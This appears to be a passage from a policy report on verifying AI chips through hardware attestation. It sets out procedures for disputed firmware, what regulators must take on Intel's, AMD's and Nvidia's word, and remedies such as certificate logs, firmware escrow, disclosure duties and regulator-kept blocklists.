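| 0 | The chipmaker deposits the firmware, its manifest and an account of the changes | Pending |
| 20 | A member objects and gives a technical reason | Disputed |
| 34 | The chipmaker must have replied | Disputed |
| 64 | Experts from three other states report on the source code | Disputed |
| 74 | The members vote | Accepted or rejected |

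While an objection was pending, the previous firmware version would remain acceptable, so no member would have to install firmware it distrusted. In a body of ten, the chipmaker's home state and the objector would not vote, and the objection would lapse unless five of the other eight voted to reject the new version. Without this rule, a rival could keep the chipmaker's customers on old firmware by objecting to every release.

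If the home state forbids its chipmaker to show the source code to foreign experts, perhaps for good commercial reasons, the body should reject the version by default. This would burden the chipmaker's customers too, but only the home state could lift the ban on showing the code.

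## What must still be taken on the chipmaker's word

An export authority and a treaty body could run the same verifier, and both would depend on the chipmaker for the same things. The table compares Intel's and AMD's server processors with Nvidia's GPUs.

| Job | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue identities | Intel certifies each processor or multi-processor server | AMD certifies a chip at a given firmware level whenever someone asks | Nvidia certifies the key in each GPU |
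| State reference values | Intel, in tables that give each firmware level a status | AMD, as firmware levels in the chip's certificate | Nvidia, in a manifest for each driver and VBIOS version |
| Announce revocations | Intel, in lists | AMD, in a list for each product family | Nvidia, in answers about individual certificates |
| Appraise the evidence | Anyone, or Intel Trust Authority | Anyone | Anyone, or NRAS |
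| Sign the verdict | Whoever appraised it | Whoever appraised it | Whoever appraised it |

A regulator can run the appraisal, set its policy and sign the verdicts itself, but the identities, reference values and revocations always come from the chipmaker. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, for example, covers both the certificates Intel issues for its processors and the lists it uses to revoke them.

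A regulator can add to this data. It can block a chip it distrusts, or measure some sample chips itself and reject any firmware it hasn't seen on them. But it can't find out alone which keys the factory put into genuine chips, what the firmware does, or which flaws and leaks the chipmaker has heard about. That leaves seven ways in which the chipmaker could let the regulator down:

| Failure | Would the regulator's verifier detect it? | Best remedy |
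|---|---|---|
| Certificates for chips that don't exist, or chips that nobody declared | No | A log of certificates, compared with production and shipment records |
| Poor protection of device keys | No | Keys generated inside the chip, and inspections |
| Approved firmware with unwanted functions | No | Source review and firmware escrow |
| Flaws disclosed late | No | A duty to warn the regulator, with records to check it against |
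| Revocations withheld | No | The regulator's own blocklist |
| Different data for different askers | Not by itself | Comparing stored copies |
| Service withdrawn | Yes, at once | Stored copies and a legal duty to supply data |

BIS probably has more to fear from Nvidia's ordinary commercial reluctance to disclose problems, such as a delay in announcing an embarrassing flaw, than from a secret function in its firmware. False certificates and altered firmware are a greater concern for a treaty body than for BIS, because the chipmaker's home state could pressure the company to produce them.

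### Certificates without chips

If a chipmaker certifies a key that isn't in any chip, an ordinary computer with that key can pass every check. Outsiders can't easily count the certificates to see whether there are too many. The IETF found that AMD's certificate service has no function for listing its contents, so a caller must already know a chip's hardware identifier to get its certificate.

The false certificates might come from a factory rather than headquarters. Nvidia (2026) describes a separate certificate authority for each factory in its documentation for network switch trays, and these authorities certify the devices directly. If Nvidia handles GPUs the same way, a dishonest manager at one factory might be able to issue extra certificates without the company's knowledge.

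A certificate log would make this much harder to hide. The chipmaker would have to enter every device certificate in an append-only log, like the one a regulator could keep for its own verdicts. The regulator's verifier would reject any certificate that lacked a log receipt. Web browsers such as Chrome already require something similar for websites' certificates. An unlogged certificate would be useless to a cheat, and a logged one would add to a total that the regulator can compare with the number of real chips:

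surplus = L − (S + I + D)

Here L is the number of certificates in the log, S the number of chips shipped, I the number in stock and D the number destroyed after certification.

Suppose the log gains 103,000 certificates for one GPU model in a quarter. The chipmaker's records show 100,000 chips shipped, 1,200 in stock and 800 scrapped, for a total of 102,000, which is 1,000 fewer than the number of certificates.

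The regulator then matches the certificates to the records by chip identifier. It finds that 600 of the surplus certificates are replacements for faulty ones, so those chips appear in the log twice. Another 150 belong to test chips that an inspector can see in the chipmaker's laboratory. No record explains the remaining 250. Because the regulator compared identifiers and not just totals, it knows which certificates these are and can block them while the chipmaker looks for the chips.

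A dishonest chipmaker could add 250 invented chips to its shipment records, so the regulator also needs figures from other companies. If the foundry that made the silicon reports 2,000 wafers with 60 chips each, and says 85% of the chips worked, that also gives 102,000 chips. But an error of one percentage point in the yield changes the total by 1,200, which is enough to hide all 250 invented chips. A count from the company that packages the chips would be more useful, because it handles them one at a time. Buyers' delivery records would also help, because the chipmaker would have to name a recipient for any invented shipment.

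For AMD, the regulator would have to count chip identifiers instead of certificates. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD generates a new certificate for each request, and each certificate covers one chip at one set of firmware levels. On several of its server processors, three of those levels can range from 0 to 127 and a fourth from 0 to 255, so a single chip could have certificates for 128³ × 256 combinations, or about 537 million.

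The same comparison can reveal real but undeclared chips. If the log and the shipment records show 100,000 chips and a treaty register lists 90,000, the treaty members can ask who received the other 10,000. This comparison would miss a chip that the factory made without logging a certificate, though the packaging company's count might include it. If one government ordered the chipmaker and its suppliers to keep matching false records, only inspections and intelligence could reveal the fraud.

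Chipmakers would object that a public log shows competitors how many chips they make. Publishing hashes instead of full certificates would hide the chip models but not the total number of chips, so the regulator might have to let only auditors see the log or publish the entries months later.

A regulator that inspects chips on delivery could also certify them itself. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, describes how a device can request a certificate for one of its keys from an outside party and store that certificate. A certificate from BIS would show that an inspector had seen the chip, but BIS would still rely on the chipmaker's design to keep the key inside the chip. Open-source security chips might one day replace the chipmaker's root as the starting point.

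### Copied keys

A genuine certificate proves little if someone has a copy of the chip's private key, and the chipmaker may be able to make one. Each Nvidia H100 gets its key during production, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide from the security company Edgeless Systems. A regulator can't tell from the finished chip whether the factory kept a copy of the key.

AMD may be able to work out its chips' signing keys at any time. The key that signs an AMD processor's reports changes with the processor's firmware levels, yet AMD can certify the new key for a chip that left the factory years earlier, given only the chip's identifier and the new levels. AMD presumably stores a secret for each chip and derives the keys from it, although its specification doesn't say so. AMD runs the system on hardware security modules, which may protect those secrets well, but the regulator would have to take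 that on trust.

Protection can also fail for many chips at once if they share a key. In April 2026, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher who claimed to have extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from one of its older low-cost processor lines. The key decrypts the device-specific SGX keys on those processors. Intel said the issue affected only that line and not TDX, and that it would update its attestation service.

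Physical attacks are another danger. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers used a genuine Intel key to produce fake evidence, as Intel acknowledged. Intel says in its security advisory *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. That is reasonable for a bank renting a server from a cloud company it trusts, but it suits a regulator poorly, because the chip's owner may be the attacker.

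Even with better software, a regulator can't detect a copied private key from a report's signature alone, and neither can the chipmaker. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, a calculation that doesn't involve the chip itself. Someone with a copy of the private key on a laptop can put any measurements in a report, and the laptop's signature will be as valid as the chip's.

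Other evidence may reveal a copy. If two operators submit reports with the same chip identifier, at least one of them isn't using the chip. If reports continue after an inspector has watched the chip being destroyed, they come from a copy. But if the owner hides the real chip and uses the copy in its place, the regulator receives only one set of reports and nothing looks wrong. To detect the copy, the regulator would need an inspector or a test of the hardware itself, such as Tee and Happel's fingerprint.

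It would help if each chip generated its own key, as O'Gara and colleagues prefer, and if outside experts tested how well the chip protected it. Even then, an owner with enough time, money and spare chips might extract a key. The regulator should therefore inspect the sites where a hidden chip would be worth the most to its owner, however good their reports look.

### Correct hashes of firmware nobody outside can read

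A matching hash shows that the chip runs the file the chipmaker approved, but it doesn't show what that file does. Nvidia lists encrypted firmware among its GPUs' security features, so the regulator may not be able to study the firmware even if it has the file. Nvidia also leaves some of the measurements undocumented.

Approved firmware can be unsafe even if the chipmaker has no bad intent. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes flaws, reported by academic researchers, that could have let an attacker with physical access run code on AMD's security processor. AMD released fixes for several server processors on 2 December 2025. Until then, even a fully updated processor with all the right firmware levels could have had the flaws.

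Someone independent has to read the source code to find such problems. The Open Compute Project has a programme for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which launched in October 2023, according to IOActive's *A SAFE Journey to Selling Devices to Cloud and Datacenter Providers* (2023). The Open Compute Project says the programme aims to reduce redundant security assessments. Without it, each cloud company would have to commission its own audits of the many devices it buys.

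An early announcement from the Open Compute Project named the security firms Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group as reviewers. The participating manufacturers were AMD, SK Hynix and Intel. The announcement didn't mention Nvidia, which may have joined since. Tetrel is also an approved reviewer, and IOActive was still advertising its reviews in March 2026.

Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes three scopes for a review:

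| Scope | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ways to attack the firmware from outside the chip, for example through debugging ports |
| 2 | Everything in scope 1, plus attacks from one part of the device on another |
| 3 | The hardware's resistance to physical attack |

IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends that a scope 3 review include studying the chip's design code as well as testing the hardware. A regulator would learn the most about how well a chip protects its keys from a review at this scope.

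The S.A.F.E. programme serves buyers who trust the manufacturer's intentions, and a regulator would need stricter terms. The manufacturer chooses its reviewer from an approved list, according to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. The manufacturer receives a full report, which it can keep private, and a short signed report, which it may publish if and when it likes. The programme has no pass mark, Tetrel notes. The Open Compute Project has since added minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D. With these, a review can confirm that a device complies, not just that "a review occurred", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

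A regulator could choose the laboratory and the scope itself and require the full report. It would also need proof that the chips run the code the laboratory read, which firmware escrow could provide. For every release, the chipmaker would deposit the source code, the compiler and the build instructions with an independent agent. The laboratory would then take four steps:

1. Build the firmware from the deposited source code.
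2. Compare the result with the file the chipmaker released, after the chipmaker has supplied a decrypted copy.
3. Calculate the measurement that the released file should produce and compare it with the reference value in the manifest.
4. Review whatever has changed in the source code since the last release.

For step 2, the laboratory would also have to confirm that the decrypted copy came from the released file, for example by re-encrypting it with the same key.

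Escrow would make it risky to ship a version that the reviewers never saw. It would do less against a programmer who disguises a harmful function as an ordinary mistake, since reviewers miss real mistakes too. It also wouldn't cover the circuits that run the firmware.

### Flaws disclosed late

A chipmaker may know for months that one of its approved versions is unsafe before publishing a warning. TechSpot reported that AMD published a bulletin about a flaw in its TPM code months after the corrected code became available. During that time, an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A regulator that relied on AMD's bulletins would have had no reason to reject the old version until the bulletin appeared.

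Technical standards don't settle how quickly known vulnerabilities must be reported. *RATS Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2025), an earlier version of the IETF draft on endorsements, left it to other specifications to ensure that statements about known vulnerabilities are up to date. Intel's year-old default tables show that even prompt publication may not be enough.

The regulator therefore needs a legal right to confidential warnings, like the one suggested for BIS. Early notice needn't disrupt the chipmaker's work, since AMD says it typically announces a higher minimum firmware level before releasing the firmware.

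The regulator could use the escrowed source code to check whether the chipmaker had complied. Suppose the code's history shows that engineers fixed a flaw on 3 March, but the chipmaker didn't warn the regulator until 20 June. The regulator could ask the chipmaker to explain the 109-day delay, and fine it if the explanation was poor. The fine should be for the delay rather than the flaw, because fining chipmakers for flaws might discourage them from looking for any.

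### Revocations withheld

A chipmaker that learns of a leaked key may hesitate to revoke the certificate, perhaps because a large customer's chips would stop working. Until it does, its revocation service will return "good" and the regulator's verifier will pass anyone who uses the key.

AMD can't use a revocation list to revoke a single chip's certificate, because these lists identify certificates by serial number and AMD gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero. AMD could revoke the certificate above it in the chain, but that would invalidate the certificates of the whole product family. It could also refuse to issue new certificates for the chip, but any it had already issued would remain valid for up to seven years. A regulator should therefore request each certificate directly from AMD instead of accepting a copy from the operator.

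Nvidia can revoke individual certificates, and one reason it can give is "on hold", which normally means that the issuer may reinstate the certificate. Nvidia's verifier attaches a warning to a certificate on hold. The regulator has to set a policy for how to treat the chip in the meantime, and "unverified" would be a sensible default.

The answers from Nvidia's revocation service also depend on a key that someone could steal. The sample answer in Nvidia's documentation comes with a certificate for the signing key that was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026. The certificate includes a standard setting that exempts it from revocation checks, so a thief with the key could have kept signing "good" answers until the certificate expired. The risk is greatest if the regulator lets operators deliver the revocation answers for their own chips.

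An old answer can cause the same problem without any theft. According to an IETF standard, a server may leave out the nonce even when the verifier asks for one. Somebody between the two could then substitute an answer from before the revocation. A regulator that has asked for a nonce should reject any answer without it.

The regulator's best protection is its own blocklist, indexed by chip identifier, that overrides a "good" status from the chipmaker. The regulator would need its own sources of information to maintain the list. Nvidia has a web page for reporting compromised keys, and Intel asks people to tell its security team if they suspect misuse of a genuine key. The law could require chipmakers to forward such reports to the regulator within a day.

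Someone who reports a leaked attestation key can also prove the leak by using the key to sign a sentence the regulator has just made up. The key should sign only attestation reports and a few related messages, so this signature shows that somebody has the key outside the chip. The regulator can then block the key without waiting for the chipmaker. A thief who keeps quiet would remain undiscovered under any disclosure rule.

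### Different data for different askers

A chipmaker could give BIS one manifest for a driver and everyone else another. Both would have valid signatures, so BIS's verifier would accept its copy. Nvidia now asks users of its services for access keys, so it can tell who is making a request. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes most of Intel's interfaces as open to anyone without identification, which makes it harder for Intel to single out a regulator.

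Verifiers can expose this by comparing stored copies. The IETF found that Nvidia's RIM Service lists all its manifests and supplies each with a SHA-256 hash and the date of its last update. BIS, a cloud company and a university could each download every manifest nightly, calculate the hashes themselves and exchange them. For 1,000 manifests, the hashes would take up about 100 kilobytes of text.

BIS and the cloud company might have the same hash for a driver's manifest one night while the university has a different one. If the update dates also differ, Nvidia may have replaced the file between downloads. If the dates are the same, Nvidia would have to explain why the files differ. It couldn't dismiss either as a forgery, because both would carry its signature.

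The three could compare root certificates in the same way. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists fingerprints for the root and intermediate certificates of some of its newer products.

Revocation answers are harder to compare because they change daily and usually only one regulator asks about a particular chip. A partner, such as a university, could repeat a random sample of the regulator's queries on the same day under its own name. If BIS got "good" for a chip and the university had got "revoked" an hour earlier, BIS could block the chip and ask the chipmaker why. If the chipmaker gave everyone the same false data, comparing copies would not reveal it.

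### Service withdrawn

If a chipmaker stops serving the regulator, the regulator will notice as soon as a download fails. How long it could keep verifying chips depends on the chipmaker. Nvidia's GPUs supply their own certificates along with the evidence, so a saved copy of the reference-value manifests would cover chips with existing firmware. Intel's registration service has to certify each server that has several processors, so the regulator couldn't add new ones without it.

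AMD says customers can download certificates for firmware levels it hasn't released yet, which would let the regulator easily collect them in advance. The regulator should test this first because, according to AMD's list of error messages, the server rejects any level above the latest one. If each of a chip's four levels might rise by up to three steps, the regulator would need 4⁴ = 256 certificates per chip, or 25.6 million for 100,000 chips. At 1,350 bytes each, the size of the one the IETF downloaded, they would take up about 35 gigabytes. Downloading them at ten requests per second would take a month.

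A law could fine the chipmaker if it stopped supplying data, but fines would have little effect if the company went bankrupt or its government forbade it to comply. The regulator would then have only its stored copies of the data. After a year without new revocation data, it could still use those copies to recognise the chips it knew and to notice when one stopped responding, but it could no longer rule out that the chipmaker had since learned of a leaked key or a serious flaw.
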